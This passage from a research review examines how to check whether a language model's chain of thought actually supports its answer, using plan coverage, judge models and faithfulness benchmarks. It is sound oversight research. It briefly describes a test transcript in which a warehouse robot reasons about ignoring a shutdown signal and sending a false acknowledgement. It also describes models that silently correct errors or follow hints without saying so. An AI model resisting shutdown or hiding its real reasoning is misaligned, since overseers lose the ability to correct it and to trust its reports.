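Mukherjee and colleagues compared asking a model for all of a step's premises at once with asking about every pair of steps separately. On correct solutions to school-level problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises when asked for them all at once, and 89% of those it listed were right. When asked about pairs, it found 99%, but only 75% of its links were right. It often counted indirect premises, which in the bottle trace would mean linking S1 to S3. The reference answers came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, but the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with only four of its premise lists.

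Asking about each pair of steps separately also takes many queries, since n steps make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Lee and colleagues split the reasoning model QwQ-32B's traces on competition mathematics into an average of about 456 steps. A trace of that length has about 104,000 pairs, although a step typically has only one or two incoming links. They instead ask for all the links into one step at a time, but still describe their method as resource-intensive.

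Mukherjee and colleagues care most about finding every premise, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to verify, while a step with an extra premise can still be verified. Extra links are a bigger problem for coverage. In the trace that skips P2, a false link from P2 to either step would count P2 as covered and raise C from 2/3 to 1.

A checker can take its labels from the 14 kinds of link in *ReasoningFlow*. Four of them, *execute*, *infer*, *backtrack* and *attack*, correspond closely to "carries out", "uses", "revises" and "contradicts". Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on links and their labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. The best language model had an F1 score of 0.65 on the same task, and 0.87 when the researchers corrected 30 of its annotations and scored the originals against the corrected versions. Some of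 that difference may come from people leaving doubtful links in place when they edit a finished list.

A model can contradict an earlier step without breaking the trace. It may write "12 × 8 = 98" and then correct the result to 96, or it may assume a false statement in order to disprove it by contradiction. The trace breaks only if a later step still uses the withdrawn statement.

If the model doesn't correct the mistake, the next two steps will give 88 and 264. Each follows correctly from the one before, so U is 1/3. Mukherjee and colleagues use the term *accumulation errors* for later steps like these, which are sound in themselves but rest on a faulty premise. They identify such steps by following the links back from each step. A report should list accumulation errors separately, because counting all three steps as unsupported would hide where the mistake happened.

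For long traces, a checker should also use Liu and colleagues' distinction between *answer-reaching* steps, which have a chain of links to the answer, and *off-path* steps, which do not. Suppose a model makes three unsupported steps on the bottle problem, abandons the attempt and then writes the sound version. U is 3/6 for the whole trace but 0/3 for the answer-reaching steps. Such cases are common. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of erroneous steps in traces from three reasoning models had no connection to the final answer. The checker should therefore report U for both the whole trace and the answer-reaching steps.

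### When the plan changes

Models often change their plans for good reasons. Suppose that after finding 96 bottles, the model decides to calculate in money instead of bottles. It replaces P2 and P3 with P4 ("multiply the total by the price") and P5 ("subtract what the broken bottles would have sold for"). It then writes 96 × 3 = 288, 10 × 3 = 30 and 288 − 30 = 258. The solution is sound, but a check against the original plan would find that the multiplication came too early and that no step subtracted 10 bottles.

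The checker can fix this by keeping each version of the plan. Version 1 contains P1, P2 and P3, and version 2 contains P1, P4 and P5. The checker tests each step against the version that was current when the model wrote it, and calculates coverage over the items in the last version. It records the announced change as a *revises* link, and coverage is 3/3.

Tracking versions of the plan also helps a checker find stale links, where a step cites a plan item that is no longer in force. Suppose the model announces the same change and writes 96 × 3 = 288, but then continues: "As in P2, subtract the 10 broken bottles: 288 − 10 = 278." It answers £278. P2 made sense while the running figure was a number of bottles, but the figure is now in pounds. A checker with only the original plan would find a step for each of P1, P2 and P3 and report full coverage. A checker that tracks versions would find that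 the last step cites a stale item and that no step carries out P5, so it would report coverage of 2/3. Software engineers find stale links by comparing dates, and a checker can use the order of the text in a chain of thought in the same way.

In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) instruct a *judge model*, a language model that evaluates another model's work, to check each version of the plan separately. The judge copies out the initial plan and notes every deviation up to the first new plan, then does the same for each new plan in turn. If it finds no plan, it must report that and not infer one from the actions. A plan reconstructed from the steps would match them almost automatically, so coverage would be uninformative.

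If every announced change were acceptable, a model could get full coverage by dropping whatever it failed to do. It could cancel P2 without a reason, answer £288 and score 2/2. Jia and colleagues give full marks only if the model explicitly justifies its deviations and unforeseen outside factors caused them. That suits an agent whose web search has failed, but it is too strict for a mathematical problem, where a model may notice a better method. *ReFIne* has a rule that fits reasoning better. It requires a model that switches to another approach to identify and explain the errors in its previous attempt. Even this rule would exclude the harmless switch to working in money. A checker can allow such changes and still list every cancelled item, with the model's reason, beside the coverage figure.

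Some checks allow no revision of the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to match an agent's planned steps to its actions. A run passes only if every planned step that the rules can score has a match in the declared order, though extra actions may come in between. When agents were given a plan that was not enforced, 12% to 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and set of tasks, and longer plans passed less often. An all-or-nothing test would produce some of that decline by itself. If an agent had a 90% chance of carrying out each item, independently of the others, it would complete 73% of three-item plans but only 35% of ten-item plans, even though it would carry out 90% of the items on average in both cases.

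### Four ways to test a link

The easiest way to test a link is to look for a literal reference. During training, *ReFIne* gives a model a third of a point for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in its reasoning, because these are the names of the trace's earlier sections. A program can run this check with almost no compute, but the check doesn't show whether the model used the section it named.

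Suppose the model writes 12 × 8 = 96 and then "Following the plan, the bottles bring in £258." The second step mentions the plan but carries out neither P2 nor P3, so its link to the plan is superficial. With that link removed, coverage is 1/3 and U is 1/2. The answer agrees with the second step, but that step is unsupported, and £258 does not follow directly from the last valid step, which gives 96 bottles. A search for the word "plan" would accept the superficial link but reject the sound trace, which never mentions the plan.

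Measuring text similarity also takes very little computation. The checker can count shared words, as in software, or compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Mukherjee and colleagues write that neither method measures whether a deduction is logically sound. In the bottle trace, "Subtract the broken bottles" shares no words with "96 − 10 = 86", the step that carries it out. A step that repeated the plan's wording but did no arithmetic would score highly.

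A judge model can recognise that 96 − 10 subtracts the broken bottles. It needs at least one query per step, or one per link for a closer check, and its verdicts are sometimes wrong. Its instructions also affect what it catches. When testing a step's logic, Mukherjee and colleagues show the judge only that step's premises, because irrelevant text makes errors harder to find. *ReFIne* has a judge decide whether the reasoning follows the plan without reordering, omitting or adding steps, so a harmless extra check would count as a failure.

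Santano's judge checks only whether the reasoning leads to the answer. It works through a fixed list of questions and stops at the first that applies. These include whether the reasoning goes in incompatible directions, whether its conclusion points to a different answer, and whether it contains too little to have produced the answer. The trace that reaches 288 but answers £258 fits the second of these questions, and the trace that has only a claim to follow the plan fits the third. The instructions rule out penalising a model for considering several directions before settling on one. They do not include comparing the steps with a plan, so the result cannot measure coverage.

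The choice of judge affects the cost. Santano first tried DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often failed to produce output in the required format, and then Claude Haiku 4.5, which missed too many of the subtler inconsistencies. The published results use a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Exact recomputation does not rely on a model's opinion. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks in which a fixed function C turns the model's intermediate work m into the one answer y that it implies. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in a list of true-or-false items with set weights, and the score is the weighted total. Over N cases, the share in which the model's answer matches its own intermediate work is

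F = (1/N) × Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

The term in brackets is 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. Across twelve models, F on the chemistry task ranged from 0.28 to 0.92. Some mismatches may only show that the models are bad at addition.

For the bottle problem, C could return the result of the last calculation. For the trace that skips P2, it would return 288, which does not match £258. Once someone has written the function, running it takes almost no compute, but most questions have no such function. Somov and colleagues also point out that a match does not show that the model used its intermediate work.

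The four tests give different results on the three faulty traces:

| Test | Skips P2, answers £258 | Cites the old P2, answers £278 | Only claims to follow the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reference | Misses it | Finds it if the program knows which items are in force | Misses it |
| Text similarity | Misses it, because P2 matches no step even in the sound trace | Misses it, because the step repeats the old item's words | Unreliable, because the result depends on the wording |
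| Judge model | Can find it, unless the judge redoes the sum | Can find it if the judge has the current plan | Can find it, unless the judge redoes the sum |
| Recomputation | Finds it | Misses it, because 288 − 10 is 278 | Finds it, because the last calculation gives 96 |

Using several tests together makes sense. A program can check references and arithmetic throughout the trace, while the judge decides whether each calculation is the one specified in the plan.

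### Translating the steps into logic

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, extend exact checking to arguments in ordinary language. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A program called Z3 then compares the translation with everything established so far. There are four possible results:

- The step follows from the established statements, and the method accepts it.
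- The step conflicts with them, and the method records a *contradiction*.
- The step neither follows nor conflicts. The language model then looks for a supporting premise in the question, a source document or common sense. If the step still does not follow, it is *ungrounded*.
- The language model cannot express the step in the available logic after several attempts, and the step is *untranslatable*.

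In Feng and colleagues' example, a boy called Charlie was born in 2005, and the model's next step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. This step does not follow until the method adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Once the premise is explicit, a reader can decide whether to accept it.

The result can depend on which premise the language model adds. In the trace that skips P2, the step 96 × 3 = 288 might become "takings = 288", which does not follow from a total of 96 bottles alone. If the language model adds that every bottle sells at £3, the step passes but contradicts the answer of £258. If it adds that only unbroken bottles sell, the step fails. In Feng and colleagues' method, a judge model can review the premises, which should catch the claim that every bottle sells.

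A supplied premise is also a problem for testing faithfulness, because it shows how the step *could* follow, but the model under test may never have used it. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method that suits a traceability check better. When a derivation needs a premise that the trace does not contain, the method inserts a placeholder, so the gap stays visible.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024:

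| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45% | 94% | 76% |
| Biomedical questions | 25% | 84% | 81% |
| Tax law | 15% | 87% | 80% |

Chains that passed were more likely to have right answers, though only slightly in biomedicine. Most chains failed, usually because a step was ungrounded. In tax law, about five in six right answers came with chains that failed. A failure may therefore reflect a real gap in the argument, a poor translation or a premise the method did not find, and someone has to read the step to learn which. Feng and colleagues note that a pass proves only that the translated steps follow from the listed premises, and the translation may not match what the model wrote.

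## How accurately do automated judges find broken links?

A program can recheck arithmetic, but most links need a judge model to decide whether one statement follows from another. To measure the judge's accuracy, researchers need traces with known faults. Some damage sound traces on purpose, while others ask people to label the unfaithful traces among those written by models. A damaged trace tests only whether the judge can spot an inconsistency, though both groups may describe their work as testing for faithfulness.

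### Reasoning that does not fit the answer

The judge in Santano's scanner checks transcripts of AI safety evaluations for reasoning that does not fit the answer. It sets aside any transcript without an answer, then looks for six kinds of inconsistency, and labels the transcript consistent if it finds none. Doing these checks in a fixed order keeps it from choosing a familiar label when a less common one fits better.

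Santano tested the scanner on 60 labelled transcripts of DeepSeek V4 Pro taking InstrumentalEval, an evaluation of whether models seek power, deceive people or try to preserve themselves. Fifteen were consistent and unedited, 32 contained an inconsistency, eight had nothing for the judge to assess, and five were borderline.

Santano made the inconsistent transcripts by editing real ones. In one, a warehouse robot reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal and perhaps send a false acknowledgement. Santano replaced its answer with "I must shut down now". In another, the answer is a detailed eight-part plan for a farming conference, and the only reasoning is one sentence in which the model states that it is organising the conference.

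With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the scanner had these results for each kind of inconsistency, listed in the order the judge considers them:

| Kind | What the judge looks for | Transcripts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text restates the question or says something generic | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues in incompatible directions | 5 | 0 | 0 |
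| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and reaches no conclusion | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning reversal | The conclusion points one way and the answer goes another | 7 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific points that the reasoning raised | 7 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

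Overall precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.71. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, precision fell to 0.73 and recall to 0.63. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a precision of 0.92 but a recall of only 0.39.

The judge scored zero on contradictory reasoning because it gave none of those five transcripts the right label, but it probably still flagged most of them as faulty. It labelled every consistent transcript correctly, and 94% of the transcripts it called consistent really were, so it passed only about one faulty transcript. The overall recall of 0.71 therefore seems to count as misses many faults that the judge detected but mislabelled. These errors matter mainly to someone who wants to know which link broke, rather than just which transcripts to read.

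These figures are rough because there were only four to seven transcripts of each kind, so a single verdict can change recall by 14 to 25 percentage points. All the transcripts came from one model on one evaluation. Santano also revised the scanner many times after poor results with Haiku, so the scanner may do worse on transcripts that weren't used to develop it.

### What the scanner found in unedited transcripts

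Santano then ran the scanner on unedited transcripts from three models taking other evaluations. The share flagged as inconsistent ranged from 0% to 26%. The 0% came from an evaluation set in a simulated company, where a model has opportunities for blackmail and leaking, but there was only one transcript per model.

Each question set in the other evaluations had 100 questions. On open-ended ethical questions, the scanner flagged about 1% of transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10% from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Rates were generally higher on multiple-choice questions about a model's knowledge of itself and its situation. In one set, the model had to say which stage of its development a piece of text probably came from. The scanner flagged 26% of Gemini's transcripts, 15% of DeepSeek's and 7% of gpt-oss's. In a set about a model's own influence, it flagged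 17% of DeepSeek's and 6% of Gemini's. Santano suggests some models cut their reasoning short when they only have to answer with a letter.

Perfunctory and absent reasoning were the most common kinds, but neither necessarily involves a broken link. Perfunctory reasoning accounted for most of Gemini's 26%, but the scanner received only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, and the full text may have been much fuller. Absent reasoning, which leaves a traceability check nothing to test, accounted for most of the flags on DeepSeek's answers about influence and oversight. In one case, the model answered "No" when asked whether it could carry a chess strategy from one conversation to another, and the reasoning field was empty.

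Some of the other flags are debatable. A mission planner asked gpt-oss whether to speed up drilling that might kill organisms near the site. The model's reasoning included the option of offering general guidance but ended with a decision to "do a brief refusal". It then answered, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The scanner flagged this as reasoning abandonment because the answer left out the guidance, but the answer matched the reasoning's final decision. Differences in rates between models may therefore partly reflect how the judge classifies such cases and how much text each company releases.

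### Finding the bad step in a mathematical solution

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested judges on a larger set of damaged traces. They started with PRM800K, a collection of model-written mathematical solutions in which people had labelled every step. They kept 450 solutions with at least five steps, all labelled correct and useful. The median solution had 13 steps.

In each solution, the researchers chose one step from the middle and had a language model rewrite it so that it sounded plausible but did not follow from the earlier steps. For example, "add 19x" might become "subtract 19x". They did not change the other steps.

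Mittal and Arike gave three judges two tasks. In the first, the judge received a single step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In the second, it received the whole solution and gave the number of the faulty step, or reported that there was none. The researchers repeated both tasks with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Flags an altered step | Flags a sound step | Flags an altered solution | Flags a sound solution | Names the exact step |
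|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% | 68% |

The high detection rates come with high false-alarm rates. Suppose an auditor gives o4-mini 1,000 solutions, of which 100 contain a bad step. At these rates, it would flag about 94 of the faulty solutions and about 364 of the 900 sound ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

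Asking about each step separately does not avoid the problem. O4-mini wrongly flags about one sound step in ten. If these mistakes were independent, about 76% of sound 13-step solutions would get at least one false alarm. A traceability check asks many such questions about every trace, so even a modest error rate per link can make a verdict of "no broken links" rare.

The judges were better at finding roughly where the fault was. When they reported a fault, they placed it within two steps of the real one 76% to 81% of the time, and tended to place it too early. An auditor could start reading at the flagged step.

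The judges also did better with symbols than with words. The altered steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical notation than those it missed. It caught 93% of changed numbers and 95% of changed operators, but only 81% of moderate rewrites, which changed more of the wording but still sounded plausible. This suggests that judges may do worse on legal or medical arguments, where most links are in ordinary language.

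The judges often missed different faults. Mittal and Arike estimate that combining them could raise detection above 98%. But if a flag from any one judge counted as a detection, the combination would also include every judge's false alarms.

### Noticing that steps are missing

Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from each solution. They asked the judges to score how complete the remaining reasoning was, from 0 to 4. For comparison, they had GPT-4.1 score the same solutions with access to the full originals and a list of the deleted steps.

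| Share of middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

Even with 70% of the middle steps missing, all three judges gave most solutions a 3 or a 4. They were also poor at ranking solutions by completeness. The correlation between their rankings and the reference ranking never exceeded 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement.

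The reference scores came from a language model, so the size of the overestimate is uncertain. Some of the deleted steps may also have been dispensable. But Mittal and Arike know how much they removed, and the scores fell surprisingly little. They think the judges score fluent text as if it were complete.

A judge that counts plan items can use the plan as a checklist, so its task is easier than that of Mittal and Arike's judges, which had to notice an absence without a list. Their results are still a reason to be wary of overall completeness scores, including the near-ceiling scores that judges give some models for following their plans. If the judge names the step that carries out each plan item, a reader can check each match.

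### Editing a trace does not make it unfaithful

In both benchmarks, the researchers inserted the inconsistency after the model finished writing, so they knew where it was. The model never wrote the edited step, so it is no evidence of how the model reached its answer. Mittal and Arike call a solution containing an illogical step "causally unfaithful", but they distinguish this structural notion from agreement with a model's internal computation. Santano states explicitly that a consistent transcript may contain entirely post hoc reasoning.

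A judge could therefore get a perfect score on either benchmark and be unable to detect unfaithfulness. Testing this ability requires traces that models produced themselves and a way to know which ones are unfaithful.

### Asking people to label unfaithful reasoning

*FaithCoT-Bench* collected over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts in language-model reasoning independently labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful. They then discussed cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and finally checked each other's labels. The benchmark excludes any case that remained unresolved. Final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Because this was measured after the experts had discussed their disagreements, it does not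 show how well two experts would agree without discussion.

The experts called traces unfaithful for two main reasons. About 42% of the unfaithful traces appeared to contain post-hoc reasoning. About 58% had what the benchmark calls a *spurious reasoning chain*, in which the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. This category includes gaps, contradictions and irrelevant steps. The most common single sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, at about 24%.

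Most of these labels therefore record something close to a broken link. A judge that finds broken links will agree with many of the labels by definition, whether or not broken links are evidence of anything about the model's computation.

The benchmark compares eleven detectors. Two are simple baselines, five change the reasoning or the answer options and look for a change in the answer, and two use the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The remaining two are judge models. *Step-Judge* inspects individual steps, which makes it the closest to a traceability check, and *Faithful-Judge* assesses the reasoning as a whole. A judge had the best F1 score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. Here are the scores, out of 100, for traces from the weaker Llama 3.1 8B and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash:

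| Subject | Model that wrote the trace | Random guessing | Step-Judge | Faithful-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Llama | 35.4 | 59.4 | 77.7 |
| Logic | Gemini | 25.0 | 42.5 | 54.7 |
| Misconceptions | Llama | 42.7 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Misconceptions | Gemini | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.9 |
| Algebra | Llama | 37.4 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Algebra | Gemini | 13.6 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| Biology | Llama | 43.8 | 69.2 | 79.2 |
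| Biology | Gemini | 20.3 | 36.7 | 42.5 |

The highest score on the benchmark was 79.2, for Llama's biology answers. Faithful-Judge beat Step-Judge in 14 of the 16 combinations. The benchmark's researchers attribute this to Step-Judge penalising mistakes, which do not in themselves make a trace unfaithful.

### Detecting unfaithfulness or detecting wrong answers

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) examines what detectors respond to on this benchmark. In the version used in the paper, 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful had wrong answers, so a detector can do fairly well by flagging traces with wrong answers.

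Angdembay and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful trace a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A method that uses only an answer key and treats every wrong answer as unfaithful scored 0.70. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini, which did not see the key, scored 0.78. The judge scored 0.83 on traces with right answers but only 0.68 on traces with wrong answers, which included most of the unfaithful ones.

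They also tried several measures that resemble parts of a traceability check. One used a small language model to decide whether each step followed from the question and the earlier steps. The share of steps that failed, which is close to U, did no better than chance for either right or wrong answers. The number of failed steps did slightly better, largely because longer traces had more of them.

Angdembay and colleagues also mapped which steps depended on which, using Mukherjee and colleagues' approach. They measured how far back each step's premises were and how close the steps came to forming a single line. Neither measure was distinguishable from chance across the benchmark.

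These are poor results for link checking, but the tests were limited. The small model, RoBERTa, dates from 2019 and is much weaker than a modern judge. The maps recorded the structure of the reasoning but not whether each link was valid. None of the measures compared the steps with a plan.

### Can people label faithfulness from the text alone?

The labels may also be wrong if, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. Nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so *FaithCoT-Bench* uses visible signs of unfaithfulness as a substitute. It leaves for future work the question of whether those signs match what the model did.

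Annotators' labels cannot always match how the model reached its answer, because a model can write the same chain of thought to derive an answer or to justify one already given. An annotator who sees only the question and the chain of thought has to give both cases the same label, so one of the labels will be wrong.

The labels have also changed. The paper reports 185 traces with right answers and unfaithful reasoning. The later release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed had only 107, although the total number of labelled traces had risen from 1,183 to 1,303. They could not recover the old labels to find out why. The annotators may also have known which answers were right, which could have made them more suspicious of the reasoning behind wrong answers.

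Some evidence suggests that the labels capture more than plausibility. Angdembay and colleagues gave Llama hints on mathematics questions it had got wrong and collected cases where it switched to the right answer without mentioning the hint. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier on a model's activations, to distinguish these traces from ones where Llama had solved the problem unaided.

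The probe separated the benchmark's wrong answers whose traces people had labelled unfaithful from those labelled faithful better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.62. A classifier trained on the text of the same traces did no better than chance. The human labels may therefore have something in common with a kind of unfaithfulness that the researchers had produced by experiment. But the effect was small, and the same test failed with Qwen 2.5 7B.

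A detector that reads a model's activations still depends on human labels if researchers use those labels to score it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes such a detector and tests it against *FaithCoT-Bench*'s human annotations. If the detector correctly found post-hoc reasoning that the annotators had missed, that detection would count as a mistake.

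### Testing judges against known causes

A better test would use traces that researchers know are unfaithful from evidence other than the text of the traces. A literature search found no study that tests a check between plan, steps and answer in this way, though two studies come close.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted option, they labelled its reasoning "motivated". If it chose that option both times, they labelled it "aligned". They left out traces with words such as "hint" or "expert", except where the hint took the form of the model's own earlier answer. A judge, GPT-5 nano, then read the hinted prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and estimated whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

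A probe of the model's activations at the end of the reasoning did better than the judge for all three models. A probe of the activations before the model had written anything did about as well as the judge, which had the whole text, so the judge apparently gained little from the reasoning.

The comparison favours the probes, because Mirtaheri and Belkin trained them on labelled examples but gave the judge, GPT-5 nano, only instructions. The judge was also a small model. More importantly for traceability, they did not ask it whether the steps supported the answer. A judge that checked those links might have done better or worse.

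Labels based on hints can also be wrong, because a model may change its answer by chance when it generates a new response. When Angdembay and colleagues reran the questions Llama had apparently needed a hint to solve, Llama got 59% of them right without one. Mirtaheri and Belkin reduced this problem by having the models always choose the most likely next word.

Researchers also disagree about what a changed answer means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. For example, the hint might have prompted the model to try a calculation that it then wrote out and used. Deciding whether a trace mentions the hint is also difficult, and the judge in that paper agreed with human annotators only 80% of the time.

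Cox and colleagues came closer to testing a link. They changed the model's answers by altering its activations, so they knew why each answer had changed. They then used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each new answer followed from the stated reasoning, assuming the reasoning was true. In a sample of 200 traces, it classified 148 answers as not following. A second run on the same traces classified 157 that way, and the two runs agreed on 179 of the 200.

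The judge found a broken link in about three quarters of traces whose answers had a known outside cause. That is encouraging, but the proportion may not hold for ordinary reasoning, because altering the activations strongly enough can make a model write nonsense. The judge found both a false premise and an unsupported conclusion in 108 of the 200 traces. Cox and colleagues also gave the judge the correct answer, which may have made it more likely to reject the model's wrong one.

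They did not run the judge on traces from unaltered models, so nobody knows how often it would have reported a broken link there. That comparison could matter a lot, because Mittal and Arike's judges flagged 40% to 55% of sound mathematical solutions.

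## When a link is broken, was the reasoning unfaithful?

A model working on the bottle problem writes 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 × 3 = 288, then answers £258. If those steps had produced the answer, it would have been £288, so something else seems to have produced £258. This is the argument for treating a broken link as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

The argument assumes that the model wrote down every step, made no slips and withdrew nothing. It also assumes that the checker had the full text and read it correctly. Any of these assumptions can be false.

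### Innocent explanations for a broken link

A link reported as broken may be intact. Mittal and Arike's judges often flagged sound solutions, so someone has to redo the calculation or reread the link before drawing any conclusion from the reported break.

The trace may be only a provider's summary. In Santano's example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to say which stage of its development a file of build settings probably came from. The visible reasoning first favoured pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of raw text, but ended by favouring evaluation because the question itself looked like a test. The model then answered "pretraining", and the scanner reported a reversal with high confidence. But the scanner had access only to a summary, so the reasoning may have returned to pretraining in text that the summary left out.

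When a link is broken, the model may have been exploring other solutions. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a finding that models like o1 reached the right answer in their first solution over 92% of the time, yet later solutions took up about 40% of the text. If a later attempt fails and the model returns to its first answer, a checker that looks only at the last calculation will report a break, even though the answer follows from an earlier step.

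An announced change of plan, such as the switch from counting bottles to counting money, causes a similar false alarm if the checker still compares the steps with the original plan. The announcement makes the trace a better record of the work, so penalising it would reward models for hiding changes of plan.

The model may also have left out a step because it seemed obvious. Ten broken bottles at £3 each come to £30, and the model could have subtracted that from 288 to get 258 without writing it down.

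Finally, the model may have miscalculated or miscopied a number. The written steps would then accurately describe its reasoning up to the slip. Such slips seem common, since many of the mismatches Somov and colleagues found disappeared when the models could use a calculation tool.

### Testing the explanations on the bottles

Each explanation predicts something different about the trace that reaches 288 and answers £258. Some of the tests use *resampling*, which means having the model regenerate the text many times from the same point.

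| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's error | £258 follows directly from the last valid step | Redo the calculation |
| Provider's summary | The full text contains the subtraction | Get the full text, or leave the case undecided |
| Exploration | The model abandoned 288, and another passage leads to 258 | Search the whole trace for 258 |
| Announced change of plan | The model replaced a plan item and followed the new one | Check the steps against the latest version of the plan |
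| Slip | The model was about to write 288 | Resample the answer, which should nearly always be £288 |
| Omitted step | The model subtracted £30 without writing it | Resample with an instruction to show every calculation |
| Remembered answer | The model saw this question in training | Ask the question again with new numbers |
| Fresh solution | The model solved the problem again from the question, ignoring 288 | Resampling should often give £258, but so would an omitted step |

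Redoing the calculation gives 288, so the break is real. If the full text is available and contains only those two calculations and the answer, the checker can also rule out exploration and an announced change of plan. Resampling can then test for a slip. If 45 of 50 new samples also give £258, the model did not simply miscopy a digit.

Asking the model how it got from 288 to 258 is less useful. Any competent model can work out that the difference is £30 and explain it as the cost of the broken bottles, whether or not it did that subtraction the first time. Changing the number of broken bottles is a better test of whether the model remembered the answer. With 12 broken bottles the right answer is £252, and a model that again writes 288 but answers £252 can't have remembered that answer.

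In the last three explanations in the table, something unwritten helped produce the answer, but they differ in how misleading the text is. If the model subtracted £30 without writing it down, its account is incomplete, but 288 was part of the calculation. If it remembered the answer or solved the problem again from scratch, it may not have used 288 at all. The experts who labelled *FaithCoT-Bench* counted skipped steps as a sign of unfaithfulness, but skipping a subtraction is a much smaller fault than writing out a calculation the model never used.

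### Right answers from wrong steps

Silent corrections are the best place to look for hidden computation, because a slip is unlikely to produce the right answer. Changing one digit of 288 can give 26 other three-digit numbers, and only one of them, 258, is correct.

The classic experiment is by Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which are now several generations old. They took correct solutions to arithmetic word problems, changed a number, deleted what followed and let the model continue. In one solution, they changed a farm's yield from 5 tons of grapes an acre to 7. The model then calculated with 5 and got the right answer, without mentioning the 7.

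Three annotators sorted the recoveries by hand. They called a recovery unfaithful if nothing intelligible in the text explained how the model had got back to the right value. These were the results on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, when the researchers raised a number by 1:

| Model | Recovered from the error | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
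| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 3% | 29% |

The annotators counted a recovery as faithful if the model wrote the right value straight after the error, even without comment. The table therefore understates how often the models failed to acknowledge the error.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found silent corrections in newer models that write their reasoning in a separate section before the answer. They put an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning and let the model finish. In one case the error led to a conclusion of $20 in the reasoning, but the model then gave the right answer, $18. On GSM8K, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 silently corrected the error in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3 4B corrected it silently in 20% of cases and openly in 43%.

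Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers or ignored the faulty reasoning. Silent corrections continued on new, unpublished problems, which counts against memorisation. They also continued when the researchers hid the question or made the answer begin "Based on my thinking above". That opening phrase is a weak test, because a model can write it and still ignore the reasoning. The answer section may also contain its own worked steps, so some of the correct calculation may be visible there.

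Their evidence from inside the models is stronger. They measured the average difference in activations between answers that silently corrected an error and answers that followed correct reasoning. A model got better at finding mistakes when they added this difference to its activations, and worse when they subtracted it. So when a model silently corrects an error, it seems to detect the error internally without mentioning it in its reasoning.

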